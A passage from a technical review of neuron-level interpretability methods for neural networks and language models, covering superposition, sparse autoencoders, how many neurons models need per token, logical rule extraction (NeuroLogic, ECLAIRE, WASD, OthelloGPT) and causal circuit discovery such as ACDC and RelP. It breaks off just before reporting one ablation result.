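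Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression more, since it carries the outputs of every layer and usually has a quarter as many entries as an MLP layer has neurons. Using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Most of her case is reasoning about efficiency, which is weaker evidence than direct measurement.

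Turner, Wu and Batson, also at Anthropic, still hold the older view that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They add that even in a perfect set of features, two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that is useless or even harmful, because features in different layers communicate through the narrow residual stream. This makes it risky to infer influence from weights alone, but it doesn't affect scores that measure what happens when the model runs.

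### Ranking learned features instead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations. It converts the activations at one place in the model into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each number by its own fixed vector and adding the results. Each number is a learned feature, and researchers can ablate it or compute its gradient, as they would with a neuron.

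The choice of unit can change a ranking. In the example network, c and d each score 0 when ablated alone. But if an SAE had learned one feature for the two neurons firing together, removing that feature would turn both off and lower y by 3, so the feature would rank first. An SAE would be likely to learn such a feature only if c and d usually fired together.

SAEs never reconstruct a model's activations exactly, so a ranking of their features can miss whatever they fail to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream left the model predicting text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

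Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits as small as SAE features do. They also name two further problems with SAE features. In splitting, several learned features share what seems to be one concept. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. Both can divide a concept's influence among several entries in the ranking, which ranking features was meant to avoid. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata also found that SAEs mostly learned copies of neurons the model already had.

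Treating directions as concepts also has critics. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary features do the same. But if a direction's meaning can change with its strength, a score measured at one strength may not hold at another. This applies to neurons too, since each one writes a fixed vector at varying strengths.

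### How long the list must be

Readable neurons are of limited use if a model needs hundreds of thousands of them at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, could do without. The experts that the router chooses for each token in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 (7.8%) with the strongest activations and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

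Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% increase raises it to 2.058 and raises perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8. Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest. Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs, that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of lost training, also applies here.

Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extended the test to 23 open models. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no separate experts. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model in each dense family.

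| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether large models are "sparse" therefore depends on whether one measures the share or the number. The number matters more to someone reading the list, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many to read.

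The 7.8% also leaves out the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same rise in loss.

All these counts are upper limits because they come from keeping the strongest activations. A score that also accounted for each neuron's effect on the output might preserve the same performance with fewer neurons. The count depends even more on the task. Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B took only about 200 neurons, with the others kept at their averages, whereas here the model has to predict every kind of token with the others set to zero. A short list of neurons can therefore explain one narrow contrast, but not everything a model does on a token.

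Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The top few neurons in a ranking for "the capital of Ireland" might therefore be easy to understand, even though removing them would not change the model's answer.

### Influential neurons and understandable neurons

A neuron is understandable if a short description predicts what it does. An understandable neuron may not be influential: neuron e is perfectly understandable but has no effect on y. A network may also depend on a neuron that nobody can describe.

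Cammarata's 90% is an average over poles, regardless of their influence. The more relevant figure for a ranking is the share of top entries that one can understand, which could be higher or lower than 90%. One uninterpretable neuron among the "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues set aside would cause more trouble than thousands of uninterpretable neurons that rarely affect anything.

Tigges and colleagues found that influence and readability tend to go together. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and short descriptions predicted those activations best. This may not hold for every kind of network, since Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a filter's effect in ResNet-50 came from weaker activations.

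Tigges and colleagues identified each neuron's functions by tracing which earlier parts of the model drove it and which later parts used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but others were polysemantic.

They then had AI agents describe each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's topic. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This test matters more for a ranking because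 it checks whether the description covers the activations that affect the output.

These results may depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most needed in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text may do something else on such inputs, and a ranking computed from ordinary text would not show this.

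The design of the model may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

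Ranking neurons by influence can make them easier to understand. *do we need sparsity afterall* selected neurons in Gemma 2 2B by their causal influence, then compared their activations across prompts. This often revealed roles, such as keeping track of a person or thing, that had been obscured in the activations of the full set. This was a small project of about 20 hours, and it remains unclear whether the approach works on other tasks.

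## Logical rules built from neurons

Logical rules explain how neurons combine to produce an answer by joining conditions on the neurons with AND, OR and NOT. A ranking of neurons can't replace such a rule, even if every neuron in it has a clear function, because many different rules share the same ranking. However, some methods for building rules start from a ranking.

### Turning activations into conditions

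We can turn a neuron into a condition that is true when its activation is at or above a threshold and false otherwise. In the example network, every activation is 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.5 works for each neuron. The network outputs yes when (a AND b) AND (c OR d) is true.

Researchers usually write rules as an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. The rule for the example network then becomes

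(a AND b AND c) OR (a AND b AND d)

Each AND is a clause. The two clauses correspond to {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, the smallest sets of neurons that are sufficient for a yes.

Some rules are shorter when written as M-of-N rules, which are true when at least M of their N conditions are true. For example, "at least three of a, b, c and d" is a single M-of-N rule, but writing it as an OR of ANDs takes four clauses.

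A rule built from thresholds can be wrong because it doesn't account for how far an activation is above or below its threshold. Suppose that a and b could take any value between 0 and 1, and that c is on. The network would then output yes whenever a + b is above 1.5, so it would output yes for a = 1 and b = 0.6, yes for a = 0.6 and b = 1, and no for a = b = 0.7. A clause with one threshold for a and one for b can't get all three right. To accept the first two cases, both thresholds must be 0.6 or lower, so the clause also accepts the third. Extra clauses with other thresholds would fit the network more closely but make the rule longer.

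### Black-box and layer-by-layer methods

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method for extracting rules from a trained network to 1988. Most of the methods in those papers suit only networks with few layers.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs on many inputs. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them. The final rules usually use only the network's inputs, because the method replaces conditions on each hidden layer with conditions on earlier layers.

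Researchers judge a set of rules by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity differs from the faithfulness of a set of neurons because measuring fidelity involves no ablation.

Black-box methods can miss a pattern that the network has learned. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) generated 1,000 examples, each with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The right answer was yes if exactly one of the first two numbers rounded to 1, a function known as XOR. A network with three hidden layers reached 96.6% accuracy. C5.0, a standard program for building decision trees, found no useful rules when trained on the network's answers, and it matched those answers only 53% of the time. A decision tree splits the data on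 one input at a time, and neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the answer by itself.

### Why the number of rules explodes

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example of layer-by-layer extraction that is small enough to do by hand. A network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each of these five properties is an input of 1 or 0. The first hidden neuron is

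n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so this simplifies to ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3). The neuron's activation is 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for every other tomato. The second hidden neuron simplifies to ReLU(red + medium + big − 1), which gives the same activations. The network answers "ripe" when the two activations add up to at least 1, so its rule is

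red AND (medium OR big)

Building these rules becomes difficult when a neuron takes inputs from many others. Each of those neurons has its own list of cases, and a rule for the next neuron needs one case from each list. With p neurons and n cases for each, that gives nᵖ combinations, so six neurons with ten cases each give a million. Many combinations contradict themselves, for example by requiring a tomato to be both red and yellow. Lal and Mithal avoid checking most of them by listing the inputs in the same order in every rule. This saves time, but the final list can still be very long.

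The method was applied to networks with only nine hidden neurons. For one network, which used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, it produced 12,802 rules. These rules match the network on every possible input by construction, but the list is too long to be much of an explanation. Listing every distinct high earner in the training data would have taken only 1,793 entries. The 553 rules that applied to at least one training example still gave a fidelity of 99.2% on their own.

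DeepRED, an earlier method, works backwards from the output. If a clause has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each can come true in ten ways in the layer before, replacing the conditions gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 clauses. If each of these also has three conditions with ten alternatives, going back one more layer gives a million. On the XOR task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues got an average of about 9,150 rules from a version of DeepRED, with a standard deviation of about 16,000. They attribute this instability to the decision trees that supply the alternatives. Small changes in the data can produce quite different trees, and the differences multiply as the method combines them.

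ECLAIRE replaces a whole clause at once. It trains a decision tree to predict, from the network's inputs, whether the clause is true. The numbers of replacements for different clauses add instead of multiplying, so ten for one clause and twenty for another make thirty. On XOR, ECLAIRE needed 87 rules and had a fidelity of 91.4%, compared with 88.1% for DeepRED.

However, ECLAIRE's trees skip any layers between the inputs and the clause, so each tree is a black-box approximation of part of the network. The method also performed poorly on a harder task, recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, where its rules were 56% accurate and the network was 95% accurate. DeepRED produced over 16,000 rules that did no better than guessing.

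### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, avoid the explosion by building rules from the neurons of a single layer. They first score how well each neuron separates one class of input, c, from all the others:

purity(t) = (share of inputs in c with activation ≥ t) + (share of other inputs with activation < t)

They try many thresholds t and keep the one with the highest purity. A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2, while one unrelated to the class scores about 1 because any threshold that improves one share worsens the other by the same amount. For each class, they keep the k neurons with the highest purity and turn each into a condition.

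NeuroLogic therefore begins by ranking neurons by what they encode instead of by their influence. If all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common, the purity for "yes" is 2 for e, 1.62 for a and b, and 1.21 for c and d. Neuron e ranks first, as it does with selectivity.

The next step is to record which of the chosen neurons are on for each input in the class. Geng and colleagues give an example with four neurons and five inputs, which produce three different patterns:

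| Number of inputs | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND p₄ |
| 2 | on | on | on | off | p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ AND NOT p₄ |
| 2 | on | on | off | on | p₁ AND p₂ AND NOT p₃ AND p₄ |

Joining the three clauses with OR gives the rule for the class, which simplifies to p₁ AND p₂ AND (p₃ OR p₄). This is the example network's rule, with a, b, c and d as the four conditions.

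A rule made this way lists the patterns found in one class, even if some of them also occur in other classes. It can also be very long, since fifteen neurons have 32,768 possible patterns. Geng and colleagues therefore train a decision tree to separate the classes using the same conditions, which drops conditions that don't help. In the four-neuron example, if every other pattern belongs to another class, a tree can reduce the three clauses to two:

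(p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃) OR (p₁ AND p₂ AND NOT p₃ AND p₄)

The last step links each condition to something a person can recognise. For numerical data, another decision tree predicts from the inputs when the neuron is on. For text, Geng and colleagues mask one word at a time. If masking a word turns a condition from true to false, they link the condition to that word and its place in the sentence, such as "sad" near the end.

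### How NeuroLogic compares with other methods

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGXplain. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) starts with rules fitted to the network's answers and adds rules from the hidden layers only if they improve fidelity. The table gives the results for XOR and for predicting whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Clauses | Conditions in total | Seconds |
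|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | C5.0 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| XOR | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 263 | 6.2 |
| XOR | CGXplain | 96.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| XOR | NeuroLogic | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | about 73 | 1.2 |
| Tumours | C5.0 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 21.8 | 72.4 | 20.3 |
| Tumours | ECLAIRE | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48.3 | 137.6 | 123.5 |
| Tumours | CGXplain | 92.4% | 94.7% | 5.9 | 21.8 | 462.7 |
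| Tumours | NeuroLogic | 92.8% | 92.7% | 5.8 | about 21 | 6.0 |

NeuroLogic's clearest advantage is speed. Geng and colleagues also report much shorter clauses, but the figures they compare measure different things. Their column for average clause length gives 6.8 for NeuroLogic on XOR and 263 for ECLAIRE. The results of Hemker and colleagues show that 263 is the total number of conditions in all of ECLAIRE's clauses. The 6.8 can't be a total, because NeuroLogic's 10.8 clauses must contain more than 6.8 conditions. NeuroLogic's totals in the table are its average clause lengths multiplied by its number of clauses. Measured by total conditions, its rules are about as compact as CGXplain's for tumours and about seven times as long for XOR.

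CGXplain's result on XOR also shows that a good rule set need not come from hidden neurons. Rules from the hidden layers brought no improvement, so the final rules were those fitted to the network's outputs.

### Rules for a model that recognises emotions

The main test of NeuroLogic used a version of DistilBERT that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT is a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Geng and colleagues built a separate set of rules from each layer, starting with 15 conditions per class. The units in these rules are coordinates of the vector that the model uses to summarise the tweet, not MLP neurons.

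| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 38.92% | 43.70% | 62.84% | 66.92% | 78.89% | 80.58% |
| Clauses, all four classes | 240 | 226 | 280 | 245 | 149 | 114 |

The rules from the last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. After the decision tree shortened the clauses, most had four or five conditions and few contained NOT. Five conditions per class were often enough, and adding more sometimes made the rules from early layers worse.

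The words linked to the main rule for sadness also changed from layer to layer. In the first two layers, they were mostly common words such as "the" and "i", while in the last two they included "sad", "depression" and "lost". These words worked better for recognising sad tweets than an existing emotion dictionary. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed tweets and false alarms, was 0.499, compared with 0.297 for the dictionary.

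### Equal accuracy is weak evidence

The near-identical accuracies don't show that the rules describe how DistilBERT reaches its answers. The rules and the model could disagree on almost 39% of tweets, because each is wrong on about 19.4% and their mistakes could be on different tweets. Geng and colleagues report fidelity for the small networks but not for DistilBERT.

High fidelity wouldn't show that a rule's neurons are influential either. In the example network, a decision tree would choose the rule "yes if e is on", which has perfect fidelity although e has no influence.

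DistilBERT's last layer could easily produce rules of this kind, because the model has finished nearly all of its computation by then. Masking words tests whether a word affects a condition, but testing whether that condition affects the answer would require changing the coordinates.

Agreement on most inputs can also hide disagreement on the inputs a network gets wrong. One of the networks Lal and Mithal studied classified cars as acceptable or not with 96.2% accuracy. A decision tree fitted to the network's outputs matched them on 95.1% of the test cars, but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. The tree mostly matched the network because both were right, so it would do little to explain the network's mistakes.

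Hemker and colleagues similarly object that when inputs are correlated, rules can match a network's answers while using different inputs. They therefore also compare which inputs matter most in the rules and in the network.

### Testing rules by changing activations

A stronger test sets the neurons in a rule to the values the rule requires and checks whether the answer follows. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to build rules. It starts from a list of units ranked by their contribution to the model's next word, then goes down the list, fixing each unit's activation in turn and altering the prompt in small ways. A unit stays in the rule only if fixing it makes the model produce its original output more often. The search stops once the model produces that output at least 90% of the time, and a final pass removes any unit that has become unnecessary.

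In the example network, we can use the integrated-gradient scores, which are 1.5 for c and d, 1 for a and b, and 0 for e. Neurons that aren't held on vary at random, and with none held on, the network outputs yes 19% of the time. Holding c on raises this to 25%. Adding d changes nothing, so we drop it. Adding a raises it to 50%, and adding b raises it to 100%. The result is "a AND b AND c", one of the two clauses in the full rule. The method correctly leaves out e, but it also leaves out d because it stops after finding one sufficient set.

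Yu and colleagues tested WASD on Gemma 2 2B, using sentences that express positive or negative opinions. Their rules had 1.5 units on average and preserved the output 91.9% of the time. Fixing the top 3 units of the original ranking preserved the output 46.4% of the time, and fixing the top 10 only 31.0%. WASD has an advantage in this comparison because it selects units using the same measure. Still, the drop from 3 units to 10 shows that high-ranking units don't always work well together.

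These rules are better evidence about how to control the model than about how it normally works. Yu and colleagues fixed each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, a level the model may never reach by itself. Also, the units are features learned by a replacement model, which imitates the original with components that are easier to interpret.

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) look for rules that predict when ablating a unit will change the model's answer. In the example network, when the answer is yes and c is on, ablating c changes the answer only if d is off, so the rule for c is "NOT d".

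The units are coordinates of the MLP layers' output vectors, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. To save time, the method ablates groups of units together and splits only the groups that might contain an influential unit. In checks against ablating every unit separately, this found 97% of the most influential units with about 2% of the compute. The method then fits rules about the question, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". In arithmetic, ablating the units it found turned at least 97.6% of right answers into wrong ones.

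Only 399 of the 1,749 influential units found across three models and two tasks had a rule that predicted their effects well on new examples. A rule counted as good if its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual effects.

### Rules for neurons that play Othello

Board games suit this kind of research because their rules are known. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. Nobody gave the model the rules, but more than 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

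Unlike NeuroLogic's rules, which use neurons to predict an answer, the rules in this study use the board to predict when a neuron is on. Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict each MLP neuron's activation from the state of every square, the last move and the pieces it flipped. Each path through the tree that leads to a high activation is an AND of conditions, and joining these paths with OR gives the neuron's rule. A typical path might be "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move.

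The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The other neurons may behave in a less rule-like way, or their rules may be too long for the trees, which allowed at most four conditions per path.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the neurons that had accurate trees with the trees' predictions, one layer after another. The model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons or set them to their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The ablations show that the neurons matter, and the replacements show that the trees capture most of what the rest of the model uses from them. This is much stronger evidence than a match between answers, because the model has to compute its moves using the trees' predictions.

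They also tested whether individual rules accurately describe what a neuron does. Most squares can become legal moves in several ways, such as through a diagonal or a row. For each square, they set to zero the neurons whose rules matched one three-square pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did.

| Effect on the probability of the legal move, 48 outer squares | Pattern in the rules | Different pattern |
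|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The damage was greater where the rules predicted it, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. The difference was smaller when Singh and colleagues included the 12 playable squares near the centre of the board. They conclude that the model also predicts these moves in ways their rules miss.

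The study covers single neurons and doesn't produce a rule for how they jointly choose a move. Othello is also a favourable case because we have a complete list of what is on each square, and no one has an equivalent list for ordinary text.

### Logical descriptions of what one neuron responds to

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used logical formulas to describe neurons in an image network that recognises kinds of place. They treated each of 512 filters as one neuron and counted it as on at the 0.5% of image positions with its highest activations. They then looked for a formula, built from labels such as "water" and "blue", that was true at the same positions. The score of a formula is

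overlap = (positions where the neuron is on AND the formula is true) / (positions where the neuron is on OR the formula is true)

The search starts with single labels. At each step, it uses AND, OR or NOT to add another label to the ten best formulas so far, then keeps the ten best results. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The best single label for another neuron was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responded to many kinds of sports ground. Its overlap rose from 0.05 with one label to 0.17 with ten.

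Across the neurons, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. Both figures are low, partly because of the strict threshold. If a label applies to 5% of positions and the neuron is on at only 0.5%, the overlap can't exceed 0.1. The comparison also favors longer formulas, since the search can keep a shorter one if it fits better.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A formula with OR can describe either kind of neuron, so they had to judge whether the concepts in it were related.

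A neuron with a clear formula may still reflect a poor shortcut. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its neurons responded to single words such as "sleeping", or to the two sentences sharing many words. The better a formula described a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher when the active neuron was better described (correlation 0.31).

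These formulas describe when a neuron is on, but not what it does to the output.

### AND-OR models of the input

A network's behaviour can also be written as a logical model that mentions no neurons. In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided each input into about ten parts, such as phrases in a prompt or patches of an image. They ran the network with every possible combination of parts masked, then fitted a model of the form

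output ≈ Σ_S A_S · [every part in S is present] + Σ_S O_S · [at least one part in S is present]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. The numbers A_S and O_S are the weights of the AND and OR terms for each set of parts S.

If a, b, c and d were parts of the input to the example network, the model would need only two terms, "a AND b" with a value of 2 and "c OR d" with a value of 3. The earlier description needed four interaction terms, three of them for the OR. Allowing OR terms can make a description much shorter.

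With enough terms, such a model can match any network on every masked version of an input, so a good fit alone means little. More surprisingly, the networks had only 10 to 79 large terms on average, out of about 2,000 possible terms for ten parts. The 100 largest terms accounted for 99.7% of the variation in output. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of large terms, assuming that the average output rises smoothly as more parts are present.

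This result arises partly because the fitting method favours short models. Each model covers only one input and its masked versions, and Zhang and colleagues state that their model isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They attribute the interactions to the network as a whole, so the model's terms don't identify any neurons to ablate.

Leaving neurons out makes it possible to compare networks with different designs. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to pairs of language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Many of the large AND terms appeared in both models with the same sign, especially those involving only one or two phrases.

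## Circuits that connect neurons by causal links

A circuit is a set of neurons or other components with directed, weighted links between them. A link from one neuron to another means that changing the first changes the second, and its weight gives the size of the effect. A circuit differs from a ranking in having links and from a logical rule in having effect sizes.

In the example network, call the two second-layer neurons P and Q:

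P = ReLU(a + b − 1), Q = ReLU(1 − c − d), y = 2P + 3(1 − Q)

The full circuit has six links. Neurons a and b each have a link of weight 1 to P, while c and d each have a link of weight −1 to Q. P and Q link to y with weights 2 and −3, respectively. The circuit leaves out neuron e because it has no outgoing link.

In a transformer, the weights alone don't determine the causal links between neurons, because attention, LayerNorm and other neurons act on a neuron's output before it reaches a later neuron. Researchers therefore estimate the links by running the model, and the links can differ between inputs.

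### Cutting links one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which finds a circuit by cutting links. To cut a link, ACDC replaces the value that one component passes to another with the value it would pass if the network were given a second input, leaving the first component's links to other components unchanged.

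ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it cuts each incoming link in turn and uses KL divergence to measure how far the prediction moves from the original. If a cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the link stays cut for the rest of the search.

Conmy and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. They treated attention heads and MLP layers as components and counted 32,000 links in the model. ACDC kept 68, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

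Here is the same search on the example network, with all five neurons on, a second input that turns them all off, and a threshold of 1 on the drop in y:

| Link tested | Drop in y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P → y | 2 | keep |
| Q → y | 3 | keep |
| a → P | 2 | keep |
| b → P | 2 | keep |
| c → Q | 0 | cut |
| d → Q | 3 | keep |

Cutting the link from c has no effect because d still holds Q at zero, but d then becomes essential. ACDC therefore does better than single ablation, which scores both neurons zero, but it still drops one of them. If it had tested d first, it would have kept c instead.

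Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected their results. The choice of replacement values can matter even more. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when these values came from a second input but recovered the whole circuit when they were zeros.

Testing links this way is practical for attention heads and whole layers, but not for neurons. The 12-layer GPT-2 has about 623 million pairs of MLP neurons in different layers, even at a single token position.

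### Scoring a link with gradients

Arora and colleagues score links between neurons with the same method they use for the neurons themselves, RelP. The score of a link from neuron s to a later neuron t is

link(s → t) = mₛ · ∂mₜ/∂mₛ

where mₛ and mₜ are the two activations and the gradient follows RelP's rules. This estimates how much of t's activation comes from s. To find how much of the target quantity passes along the link, they multiply t's own score by the share of its activation that comes from s:

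flow(s → t) = [link(s → t) / mₜ] · score(t)

For example, if t has an activation of 4, of which 3 comes from s, and t's score is 2, then the flow is ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

In the example network, the flows from a and b to P are 2 each. Their total of 4 exceeds P's score of 2 because P's formula contains a constant, −1. Neurons c and d have no measurable link to Q because Q is saturated. A circuit built from these scores would contain a, b and P, but none of the neurons in the OR.

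The link score can measure either a total or a direct effect. If s affects t partly through a neuron r in a layer between them, the total-effect score for the link from s to t includes that part, even though the links from s to r and from r to t already include it. To measure only the direct effect, Arora and colleagues treat the outputs of the MLP layers in between as constants when they compute the gradient, which blocks the route through r.

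They compared the two versions on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the links with the largest flows, and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing links. With direct effects, about 10% of the candidate links gave a faithfulness of over 80%. Total effects and integrated gradients with ten steps both did worse.

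This tests the links indirectly, because it ablates only the dropped neurons. Two neurons that stay in the circuit can still affect each other, even if the search discarded the link between them. The result therefore shows that the link scores lead to a good set of neurons, but not that each surviving link is real. Ten percent of the candidate links is still tens of thousands, far too many to read.

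### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for these steps in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their target was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

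This left 257 neurons. They used a language model's descriptions of each neuron to pick 23 with especially clear meanings, then sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a single number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

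Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Other neurons may compensate for this group, as c and d compensate for each other, or the model may not need a general concept of a state to get from Dallas to Texas. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The six groups match those in an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced learned features in a different model. Arora and colleagues find this match striking, but they chose the 23 neurons by hand when the earlier groups were already known, so the steering results are stronger evidence than the match.

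One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. In most cases they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model finds the state before the capital.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

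Picking 23 neurons out of 257 by hand is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It starts from the same kind of circuit and gives each neuron an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers. The first list estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the most likely next words.

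ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are on each list, counting negative similarity as zero, and combines the two values with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 · input · output / (input + output)

If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their output similarity is zero, so the combined value is zero too. This keeps neurons with opposing effects in separate groups. A clustering algorithm groups the neurons using the combined values, averaged over prompts. The researchers choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

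One language model writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from the description. On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the average correlation between predicted and actual input profiles was 0.77 for the machine's descriptions and 0.78 for an expert's. For output profiles, the averages were 0.81 for the machine's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the machine, because its description could be the best of 20 attempts as judged by the same score.

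With nothing ablated, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues then set each of ADAG's groups to zero:

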